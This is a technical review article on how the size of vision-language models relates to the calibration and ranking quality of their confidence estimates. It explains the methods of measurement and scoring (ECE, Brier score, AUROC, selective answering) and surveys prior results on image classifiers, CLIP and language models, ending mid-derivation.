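# How model size affects the calibration and robustness of vision-language model confidence

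## How vision-language models express confidence, and how it is scored

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and, in the most common kind, writes text as output. For example, it can answer a question about a chest X-ray, a chart or some frames of video. Its *confidence* is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that should reflect how likely its answer is to be right. The number may come from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, from an estimate it writes on request, or from how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Several research groups have studied whether larger models, meaning models with more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), give more trustworthy confidence than small ones. Their findings disagree, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they obtained the confidence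 number and how they scored it.

Confidence is useful in practice because it lets a system defer when it is likely to be wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a study of image and text classifiers whose definitions most later work adopted, gives two examples. A car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about an obstacle, and a diagnostic network should pass the patient to a doctor when its confidence is low. In the general scheme, called *selective answering*, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed Google model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about videos. The model's error rate was 23.6% when it answered almost every question. Applying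 a threshold to its stated confidence reduced the error rate among the remaining answers to 9.4%, but left more than a third of the questions unanswered. If confidence had been unrelated to correctness, the threshold would have removed right and wrong answers in equal proportion, leaving the error rate unchanged.

Developers publish little about how well their models' confidence is calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and finds results on dozens of benchmarks but no figure for how well confidence matches accuracy. The evidence therefore comes from outside researchers. Evidence on the effect of size comes mostly from open models with 0.5 to 78 billion parameters, because the leading closed developers do not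 disclose their models' sizes.

### What the parameter count measures

Most generative vision-language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, each describing one patch. A connector converts those vectors into the language model's input format so that they can be combined with the text in one sequence. The language model then processes the sequence and writes the answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time.

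The three parts differ greatly in size. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family whose ordinary ("dense") models have 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. The vision encoder has about 300 million parameters in the two smallest and about 400 million in the others. The connector is a small two-layer network that combines each two-by-two block of visual features into one visual token. From the smallest dense model to the largest, the language model grows sixteenfold and the encoder by about a third. Comparing these models is therefore nearly the same as comparing language models that receive the same visual input. This matters for confidence because an encoder that fails to capture a hairline fracture will probably fail at every model size, and a larger language model can at best detect that something is missing.

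Mixture-of-experts models also complicate comparisons by size, because they use only part of the network to process each token. The largest Qwen3-VL model has 235 billion parameters in total but uses 22 billion per token, so it is about seven times as large as the 32-billion model by total parameters and smaller by parameters used per token. Differences in training also make it hard to isolate the effect of size. The Qwen Team's recipe ends with fine-tuning on worked reasoning, imitation of stronger models and reinforcement learning, and another developer's will differ at each step. A fair test of size therefore compares dense models of one family that share a training recipe and run at the same numerical precision. Few published comparisons meet all of these conditions.

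### Four ways to read confidence

**Token probability.** At every step the language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. If $x$ stands for the image and question and $y$ for an answer of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The product shrinks as answers get longer. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and twenty give 0.12, though the model was no less sure at any step. Researchers therefore often average the logarithms over the answer and convert back:

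$$c_{\text{token}}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})\Big)=p(y\mid x)^{1/T}$$

One confidence score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for an answer of any length if every token has probability 0.9. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which studied text-only models, notes that this averaging works well in practice but has little theoretical justification. It amounts to assuming that long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. It also gives "the" the same weight as the word that names the disease in a diagnosis, which is one reason some researchers use the single most uncertain token instead.

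Multiple-choice questions are easier, because the answer is one label. Dang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Instinct vs. Reflection*, took the log-probability $z_k$ that a vision-language model gave to each option label and normalized over the $K$ options:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

The confidence is the largest $p_k$. Because the $p_k$ sum to 1 across the options, it measures how strongly the model favors one option relative to the others. It can be 0.9 even when the model scores all four options as implausible.

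A model gives **stated confidence** when the prompt asks it to write how sure it is, as a percentage or a phrase. This method needs only text, and *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the rise of closed models with text-only access as a main reason to study it. *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026), a paper on when visual question-answering systems should abstain, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic interfaces for frontier models either no longer return log-probabilities or never did.

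Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense object that a stated confidence number mixes two things: whether the model has a usable signal of its own uncertainty, and whether it puts that signal into words accurately. Small scoring conventions also affect the results. When a model left out the number or broke the required format, Dang and colleagues entered 50 on a scale of 100. That is a reasonable default, but if small models break formats more often than large ones, it will make them look moderately unsure for reasons unrelated to uncertainty.

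**P(True).** *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced P(True) with text-only models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. The model answers a question, then is shown the question and its proposed answer and asked whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. Its confidence is the probability it assigns to (A). P(True) is therefore also a token probability, but it is measured on the True/False reply instead of the original answer. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to twelve open vision-language models of 2 to 72 billion parameters, normalizing the probability over the two options. The method requires access to token probabilities and a second pass through the model, which roughly doubles the computation per answer.

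**Agreement among samples.** A language model usually picks each token at random according to the tokens' probabilities, and a *temperature* setting controls how random the choice is. If you ask the model the same question many times, the share of sampled answers that agree with the chosen answer can serve as its confidence. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) drew twenty samples per question from vision-language models of 2 to 38 billion parameters.

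With free-form answers the difficulty is that "Paris" and "It's Paris" look different and mean the same. Kuhn and colleagues dealt with it through *semantic entropy*. Their method samples several answers, groups those that share a meaning, and computes how widely the probability spreads over the groups. For the grouping, a separate language model checks each pair: two answers belong together if each one logically implies the other in the context of the question. With $c$ for a group of equivalent answers,

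$$SE(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,\log p(c\mid x),\qquad p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x)$$

In their example, the question is the capital of France. If the model gives "Paris" probability 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the first two answers form one group with probability 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.33. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) lists a version called discrete semantic entropy for models whose probabilities aren't available. It uses the number of samples in each group instead.

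Sampling takes a lot of computation. Seifi and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy with ten samples takes eleven times as much as a plain answer. Sampling is also less informative for short answers, which have little room to vary. In their tests, multiple-choice answers fell into only 1.4 to 2.3 groups on average, compared with more than five for free-form answers. Agreement is evidence only of consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake in all twenty samples gets a confidence of 1. Byun and colleagues saw something close to this on medical images, where the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had a mean agreement of 0.943 but answered only 60.5% of the questions correctly.

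These signals can differ for the same answer. Dang and colleagues often found high stated confidence alongside a low token probability, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that either one may be well calibrated while the other is not. A claim that "confidence improves with size" is therefore ambiguous unless we know which signal the researchers measured.

### Scoring the match with accuracy

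For each answer $i$ the scores below need two numbers, the confidence $c_i$ and the correctness $a_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Guo and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{answer is right}\mid\text{confidence}=p)=p$$

Of a hundred answers with confidence 0.8, eighty should be right. No finite test can check this for every $p$, since few answers will share exactly the same confidence. The usual way out is to sort the answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, for instance 0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, and to compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by the number of answers in it:

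$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

A plot of accuracy against confidence for the same bins is a reliability diagram. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence.

The *overconfidence gap*, mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole test, is a cruder measure than ECE. ECE is never smaller than the gap's absolute value, and the two are equal when a model is overconfident in every bin. In the medical test of Byun and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had a gap of 0.338 and an ECE of 0.340, so nearly all of its calibration error was overall overconfidence. A larger model can therefore have a lower ECE simply because it is more accurate. If a small model is right 60% of the time and a large one 80%, and both give 95% confidence on every answer, their ECEs are 0.35 and 0.15, even though neither model's confidence helps distinguish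 its right answers from its wrong ones.

The bins cause trouble of their own. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, showed that with bins of equal width one or two of them, near the top of the scale, usually hold most of the predictions, and that overconfident and underconfident answers inside one bin cancel out. They proposed *adaptive calibration error* (ACE), which moves the boundaries so that each of $R$ bins contains the same number of answers. For a single confidence per answer it reduces to

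$$\text{ACE}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\big|\text{acc}(r)-\text{conf}(r)\big|$$

while the original also averages over the classes of a classifier. Byun and colleagues made ACE their main measure because the confidences of their models crowd together near 1.0. The names are not always a guide to what researchers computed: Kadavath and colleagues report an "ECE" from ten bins of equal population, which by Nixon's terms is closer to ACE than to the ECE of Guo and colleagues.

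Small test sets inflate both measures. Because the formula takes absolute values, chance deviations in different bins add up instead of canceling out. If a perfectly calibrated model has twenty answers at 0.8 confidence in a bin, its accuracy there will differ from 0.8 by about 0.07 on average. With six answers, the average difference is about 0.13. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that the bias of the standard binned estimate is worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that bins with equal numbers of answers give estimates closer to the true error. A difference of 0.02 in ECE between two models on a few hundred questions may well be noise.

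The *Brier score* does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-a_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense prefer it to ECE in one respect. A model can bring its ECE to zero by giving its overall accuracy as the confidence of every answer, whereas the Brier score reaches its minimum only when the probabilities match the true frequencies. Nixon and colleagues note that it splits into parts, calibration being one of them. If one groups the answers by their confidence value, with $n_g$ answers in group $g$, confidence $c_g$, accuracy $a_g$ and overall accuracy $\bar a$, the split is

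$$\text{Brier}=\sum_g\frac{n_g}{N}(c_g-a_g)^2-\sum_g\frac{n_g}{N}(a_g-\bar a)^2+\bar a(1-\bar a)$$

The first term of the Brier score is the squared calibration error. The second rewards confidence values that sort the answers into groups of different accuracy. The third depends only on accuracy and is largest when half the answers are right. This last term can make Brier scores misleading when comparing models of different sizes. On programming problems, Kadavath and colleagues found that the score did not improve with size, because the smallest models failed almost every problem and could score well by giving low confidence throughout.

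### Scoring the ranking

A hospital that wants to send the doubtful tenth of its cases to a radiologist needs to know which cases those are. For this purpose it is enough that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones, whatever the numbers themselves. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

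$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(c^{+}>c^{-})+\tfrac12\Pr(c^{+}=c^{-})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Seifi and colleagues measured the entropy of the most uncertain token in short answers, meaning how widely the probability spread over possible tokens at that position. This signal reached an AUROC of 0.62 when it was read at the low temperature the models used to write their answers, and 0.75 when it was read in an extra pass at a higher temperature.

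AUROC depends on order alone. Any adjustment that raises or lowers all confidences without changing their order leaves it where it was, and this includes Platt scaling, a common way of correcting confidence after the fact. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for choosing it: stated confidence often sits on a distorted scale, and agreement among a handful of samples comes in coarse steps, so a measure that takes their numbers literally would punish them for the wrong fault. The opposite complaint appears in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026), which compares two predictors that are right 65% of the time, one reporting 65% and the other 99% on everything. The calibration errors are 0 and 0.34, the AUROC is the same. (It is 0.5 for both, so neither would be any help in ranking answers.)

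AUROC has a further weakness when comparing models of different sizes, because each model is scored on its own errors. As a model improves, it makes fewer easy mistakes, and the ones that remain may be harder to tell from right answers. Kadavath and colleagues found some evidence of this in their text-only models, where answers written by the smaller models were easier to sort into right and wrong, whichever model did the sorting. Equal AUROCs at 2 and 32 billion parameters could therefore hide some improvement in the larger model's confidence estimates.

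The *risk-coverage curve* shows what a ranking is worth in use. In the notation of Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, coverage is the share of questions that the system answers and selective risk is the error rate among them. For a threshold $\tau$,

$$\text{Cov}(\tau)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf 1[c_i\ge\tau],\qquad \text{Risk}(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i\mathbf 1[c_i\ge\tau]\,(1-a_i)}{\sum_i\mathbf 1[c_i\ge\tau]}$$

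where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold moves the system along the curve, towards fewer answers and, if the ranking is any good, fewer errors. The deferral here is the work of the surrounding system, which can pick any threshold after the fact. *GLiDE* (2026) separates it from explicit abstention, where "I don't know" is one of the answers a model may choose and training decides how often it does so. (Some systems instead return a *prediction set*, several candidate answers built to contain the right one with a chosen probability.)

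Researchers summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better, or by coverage at a fixed risk, which is the share of questions the system can answer while keeping its error rate below a limit such as 5%. The two measures can lead to very different conclusions. Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested OpenAI's o3 on V\* Bench, a set of questions about fine detail in large photographs. The area was 9.1 with the model's own stated confidence and 8.4 with a separately trained scorer that also examined the image crops behind each answer, a modest gain. But coverage at 5% risk was zero with stated confidence and 23.1% with the scorer. A few mistakes among the most confident answers hardly change the area, but they are enough to make a strict error limit unreachable.

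Even a well-calibrated model may have to withhold many correct answers to reduce its errors if its confidence does not rank right answers above wrong ones well enough. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulated a text-only model with well-calibrated confidence, an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 and above. Published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. The exact losses are specific to one simulated distribution, but the general point applies beyond it.

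Accuracy also affects the risk-coverage curve. At full coverage, selective risk equals the model's error rate, so a more accurate model has lower risk there and usually at lower coverage too, even if its confidence ranks answers no better.

### A toy example

Suppose model A in the table answers 100 questions, gets 90 right and gives every answer a confidence of 90%. All answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the ECE is zero. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Model B gives the same answers, but with 65% confidence on the right ones and 45% on the wrong ones. Model C is less accurate and highly overconfident, with 99% confidence on its 60 right answers and 95% on its 40 wrong ones.

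| Model | Right / wrong | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | ECE (ten equal-width bins) | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| B | 90 / 10 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 1 |
| C | 60 / 40 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1 |

B's correct answers make up 90% of the total, and their confidence of 0.65 is 0.35 below their accuracy of 1. Its wrong answers make up the other 10%, and their confidence of 0.45 is 0.45 above their accuracy of 0. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.36. All of C's answers fall in the top bin, where mean confidence is 0.974 and accuracy is 0.6, a gap of 0.374.

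Model A has the best ECE and Brier score, but it is useless for deferral because a system built on it can only answer everything, with 10% errors, or answer nothing. With B, a threshold of 0.5 accepts exactly the 90 right answers. C has the worst scores in the table, yet a threshold of 0.97 perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Finding such a threshold requires labelled examples. An operator who trusted C's confidence and set the threshold at 0.9, expecting at most one error in ten, would accept all 100 answers, 40 of them wrong. The same threshold would reject every answer from B.

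Adaptive calibration error (ACE) can also mislead when many answers have the same confidence. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its hundred confidences are identical, so software needs some other way to split them into ten bins of ten. If it splits them at random, the wrong answers will spread unevenly across the bins and ACE will be about 0.07 instead of zero. Stated confidence is prone to this problem because models tend to repeat a few round numbers.

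*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) makes the same point in its appendix with only two predictions, and concludes that calibration and ranking are logically independent and need to be evaluated together. Real models lie between these extremes, but the two scores need not move together as models grow. A study that reports only ECE and one that reports only AUROC can reach opposite conclusions about the same models, even if neither has made a mistake.

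### Match, ranking and change

Larger models could have "better" confidence in at least two senses: their confidence could match their accuracy more closely, or it could more reliably rank their right answers above their wrong ones. Ortiz adds that confidence should respond properly when the input changes, which no score on a single test set can check. Confidence should stay the same if someone rewords a question without altering its meaning, but fall if someone blurs the image or removes part of the evidence, at least where the missing part mattered. The formal measures of this behaviour compare the same question before and after the change.

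In Ortiz's experiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash was well calibrated on the full video input of up to 18 frames per question, with an ECE of only 0.018, and the confidence threshold sorted its answers usefully. But when Ortiz asked the same questions with 6 frames, the median stated confidence stayed at 0.9, and a token-probability signal from a separate prompt behaved the same way. Ortiz concludes that the model does not detect when it has too little evidence.

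The data do not fully support that reading. A third of the questions were about things visible in a single frame, so there was little reason for confidence to drop on them, and a median can stay the same while the lower part of the distribution shifts. The lower part did shift here. The threshold that had accepted 63.7% of the answers with about 9% errors now accepted 53.7%, again with about 9% errors. Answering fewer questions at a similar error rate is roughly what one would want from deferral. But the test covered only one model of undisclosed size on 300 questions, so it cannot show whether a smaller or larger model would have done the same.

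## What image classifiers, CLIP and language models showed about size

Earlier work on image classifiers suggested that bigger networks are more overconfident, while work on language models suggested that bigger models are better calibrated. Vision-language models build on both kinds of model, so it matters where each expectation came from and how well it held up.

### Image classifiers

The expectation that calibration worsens with size goes back to Guo and colleagues, who trained ResNets, a type of deep image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They added layers to one series of networks while keeping 64 filters per layer, and added filters to another while keeping 14 layers. ECE grew substantially in both. They also compared a 110-layer ResNet with LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, and measured ECEs of 0.165 and 0.049 respectively. The two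 series are better evidence about size, because ResNet and LeNet also differ in architecture.

Their explanation starts from the quantity that training minimizes, the negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i)$$

Here $p(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of training image $i$. Once the network labels almost every training image correctly, it can lower this loss further only by raising those probabilities toward 1. A larger network can raise them further, and the inflated probabilities carry over to new images, where the network is wrong more often. Late in one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test loss rose. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved this explanation. It also depends on a training set small enough for the network to fit, and their CIFAR-100 training set had only 45,000 images.

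The remedy they recommend is *temperature scaling*, a form of recalibration with a single adjustable number. It divides the network's raw scores $z_k$ (its logits) by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

One chooses the temperature $T$ to minimize the loss on labelled examples held out from training. Suppose three classes have scores of 4, 2 and 0. The top class gets a probability of 0.87 at $T=1$ and 0.67 at $T=2$. The same class ranks first at any temperature, so accuracy does not change.

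Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.013, and LeNet's from 0.049 to 0.020. The ResNet, the deeper network, was much worse calibrated than LeNet before the correction but slightly better calibrated after it. The same reversal happened on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes. Most of the deeper network's extra calibration error was general overconfidence, which adjusting a single parameter could correct.

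The trend looked weaker four years later, when Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. These included transformers and other designs that Guo and colleagues could not have tested. Within most families, the larger models still had slightly higher calibration error on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard set with 1,000 classes, but they were also much more accurate. From a smaller to a larger Vision Transformer (ViT), the classification error rate fell from 0.194 to 0.118 while ECE rose from 0.010 to 0.017. On blurred, pixelated or otherwise damaged images, the larger models in most families had lower calibration error.

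Size did not explain the differences in calibration between model families. At equal accuracy, ViT models were better calibrated than BiT models, which are scaled-up ResNets, and neither changing a BiT model's size nor pretraining it on more data closed the gap. After temperature scaling, a BiT model with 25.5 million parameters had an ECE of about 0.018 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. A BiT model with 388 million parameters had an ECE between 0.024 and 0.031, with no steady trend as the data grew. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters most, because the two best-calibrated families do not use convolutions, the sliding filters that ResNets rely on.

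Even the modest trend within families is uncertain, because among BiT models the number of bins determined whether more accurate models appeared to have higher or lower ECE. ECE is biased upward when bins contain few examples, and this bias is largest for less accurate models, which are usually the small ones. Fine bins can therefore make small models look worse calibrated than they are.

The larger model's slightly worse calibration hardly mattered for deferral. Minderer and colleagues compared a large and a small BiT model in a system that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The large model's error rate was 0.08 lower and its ECE was 0.009 higher. It had a lower total penalty at every abstention rate up to 70%.

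### CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, brought text into image classification without writing any. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, and training on web images with their captions adjusts both so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a photograph, the user writes a prompt for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP computes the similarity $s_k$ between the image's vector and each prompt's vector. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

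$$p_k=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The similarities are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so the differences between classes are small. The learned temperature $\tau$ magnifies them. If the first of two classes leads by 0.02, its probability is 0.505 at $\tau=1$ and 0.88 at $\tau=0.01$. The value of $\tau$ therefore strongly affects CLIP's confidence, but training sets it for matching images with captions, and it may not suit a particular classification task.

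Minderer and colleagues included two CLIP models and judged them well calibrated for their accuracy. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 51 CLIP models with 127 ordinary ImageNet models and found that the CLIP models were not consistently better calibrated. CLIP models trained on 80 million pairs from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, were much worse calibrated than standard classifiers. Calibration also differed between models that had similar accuracy but were trained on different amounts of LAION data. Tu and colleagues identified the source and quantity of the training data as the main factors. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) likewise traces CLIP's good reputation mainly to models trained on WIT, the collection that OpenAI used. A trend across CLIP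 sizes is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size unless the models share their training data.

Temperature scaling helped CLIP more than it helped other models. In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested 35 models, most of them variants of CLIP, and fitted a temperature for each. Their mean ECE fell to 0.05, while that of the ImageNet models rose to 0.15. A temperature fitted on photographs still worked on sketches, and one fitted on ten broad classes worked on a test with different classes. Fitting on forty or fifty labelled images worked nearly as well as fitting on the full calibration set. We would expect these results if most of the error came from a badly set $\tau$. Raw ECE is therefore a poor way to compare CLIP models of different sizes, since much of any difference may disappear after temperature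 scaling with fifty images.

Direct comparisons of size are rare. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,600 experiments with eight CLIP-type models on medical images, but it did not set out to vary size. Its closest comparison is between two CLIP models, one with a 50-layer ResNet as image encoder and the other with a 101-layer ResNet. The researchers adapted both to grading diabetic eye disease by tuning the prompts and leaving the encoders fixed. The larger model was somewhat worse calibrated, with an ECE of 0.058 against 0.044 on familiar datasets and 0.170 against 0.151 on unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar datasets, the larger model's accuracy was also ten percentage points lower, which may explain its worse calibration there.

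Other differences in the same benchmark were much larger. Two CLIP models had ECEs of 0.337 and 0.158 on the unfamiliar datasets, although their ViT encoders were nearly equal in size; one divides the image into smaller patches. ECE also varied with the random seed. For the least stable model on the eye images, the standard deviation across seeds was 0.025, more than the gap between the two ResNets. Even without this variation, comparing one pair of models would not establish a trend.

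### Language models

The optimistic expectation that larger models are better calibrated comes from text-only models. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) compared versions of T5, a model that reads a question and writes an answer, with up to 11 billion parameters. Larger versions were usually more accurate and better calibrated. The paper notes that this contradicts Guo and colleagues, and it suggests that the training data explain the difference. A ResNet can fit all of CIFAR-100, but a language model trains on so much text that the amount of data does not limit it. If that is right, training does not push language models towards inflated probabilities in the same way.

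Kadavath and colleagues provided stronger support, because their four models came from one series with a shared training setup. Calibration error on the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, fell as the models grew. It fell further when the prompt included a few solved examples. The models' judgments of their own answers, called P(True), also improved with size. Kadavath and colleagues noticed no link across the BIG-Bench tasks between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration, which is some evidence against the idea that calibration improves only because accuracy does.

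The result depended on the model seeing the options with letter labels and answering with a letter, so that each option was a single token. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse.

Most of these tests also used base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers turn base models into assistants through post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that rewards answers people prefer. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar loss of calibration in their own RLHF models, but a simple temperature adjustment corrected much of it. As with the deep ResNets, the models' confidence was on the wrong scale but still usable.

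*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Among answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were correct. For GPT-3.5, only 55% were correct at a similar probability. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale. But OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or the details of its training method, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from the models' other differences.

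Later work qualified the optimistic result. *LitCab* (2023) found that larger LLaMA models were better calibrated on short answers, but not reliably on longer ones. GPT2-XL, an older and much smaller model, was better calibrated than the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA, though less accurate. Vicuna-13B, which is LLaMA-13B fine-tuned on conversations, was much worse calibrated than the original despite being the same size.

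*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) goes further and finds hardly any effect of size in base models. It measures calibration over the meanings of answers, so different wordings of the same answer count together. By that measure, even models with a billion parameters or fewer were remarkably well calibrated. Training stage mattered more than size. The paper compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version that then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The paper attributes this to DPO's loss, which, unlike the loss used for predicting text and imitating examples, is not lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Asking for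 step-by-step reasoning before the answer could also cause miscalibration.

This seems to conflict with Kadavath and colleagues' results, but the two papers measured different things. To choose among lettered options, a model must connect each letter with the content of its option. Small models may do this badly even when they spread probability reasonably over their own freely written answers. This could explain the apparent conflict, but neither paper tested it.

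The trend is weaker again for continuous text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's uncertainty at each step of its own writing with how badly it predicts real text. The gap between the two shrank with size at an exponent of about −0.10, so a model ten times as large would have a gap only about 20% smaller. The trend was visible on code, but on ordinary text, models of different sizes were about equally miscalibrated. The developers of most of the model families did not publish their training details, so even this slow improvement may not be due to size alone.

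*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) offers a much simpler account of stated confidence, in which larger models are better calibrated because they are more accurate, not because they are more cautious. It tested several families of small text-only models on school science questions (ARC) and on questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). In every family, accuracy rose with size and ECE fell, but stated confidence hardly changed, with a median between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests.

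The same study found that the necessary correction depended heavily on the task. The best temperature for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 was 0.97 on the science questions, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on the misconception questions. Unlike CLIP's temperatures, which carried over well from one set of classes to another, the temperatures for small language models' stated confidence did not carry over well between tasks.

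### From text and labels to answers about images

The language-model results are a better guide to models that write answers about images, because nearly all the parameters added in the larger models of a family are in the language model. The mechanism that Guo and colleagues described could still occur during fine-tuning if a large model sees a small set of image questions often enough to fit all of them.

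The safest expectation to carry over to vision-language models is that ECE falls when accuracy rises and confidence stays high, because this follows from how ECE is calculated. But a larger language model may be no more accurate on images whose relevant detail the vision encoder misses. ECE may then stay the same, or get worse if the larger model is also more confident.

The effect of post-training is harder to predict. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, at 7 and 13 billion parameters, along with Qwen-VL, before and after fine-tuning. Accuracy and mean confidence both rose after fine-tuning, and calibration improved on more sets of image questions than it worsened on. These results are compatible with the findings on RLHF and DPO, because LLaVA is fine-tuned to imitate example answers and not on preferences. But "post-training harms calibration"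 is too broad a rule to apply to vision-language models without checking which kind of training they had.

Of these findings, CLIP's easy recalibration is the least certain to transfer to generative models. CLIP gives every candidate class a probability, but a generative model does so only when restricted to a list of options. Tu and colleagues did not test LLaVA-type models and noted that these lack a built-in classification confidence.

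Text-only experiments also leave out errors specific to images. When asked the color of a banana in a photograph, a language model can give "yellow" a high probability from the question alone, even if the banana is green or too dark to see. A larger language model has learned more about what is usually true, which could make its confidence better calibrated on typical pictures and worse on unusual ones. To test this, researchers need to compare models of different sizes within one vision-language family, on questions that require the image.

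## Calibration error in small and large models

Most comparisons of small and large vision-language models report expected calibration error (ECE), which higher accuracy can lower by itself. To judge whether larger models give better confidence estimates, we need to know how much the difference in accuracy alone would change ECE.

### How accuracy enters the error

ECE equals the overconfidence gap when a model is overconfident in every bin, because the absolute values in its formula then make no difference and the weighted bins add up to averages over the whole test:

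$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\big(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\big)=\bar c-\bar a$$

Here $\bar c$ is mean confidence and $\bar a$ is accuracy. If this holds for a small model and for a large one, their ECEs differ by

$$\Delta\text{ECE}=\Delta\bar c-\Delta\bar a$$

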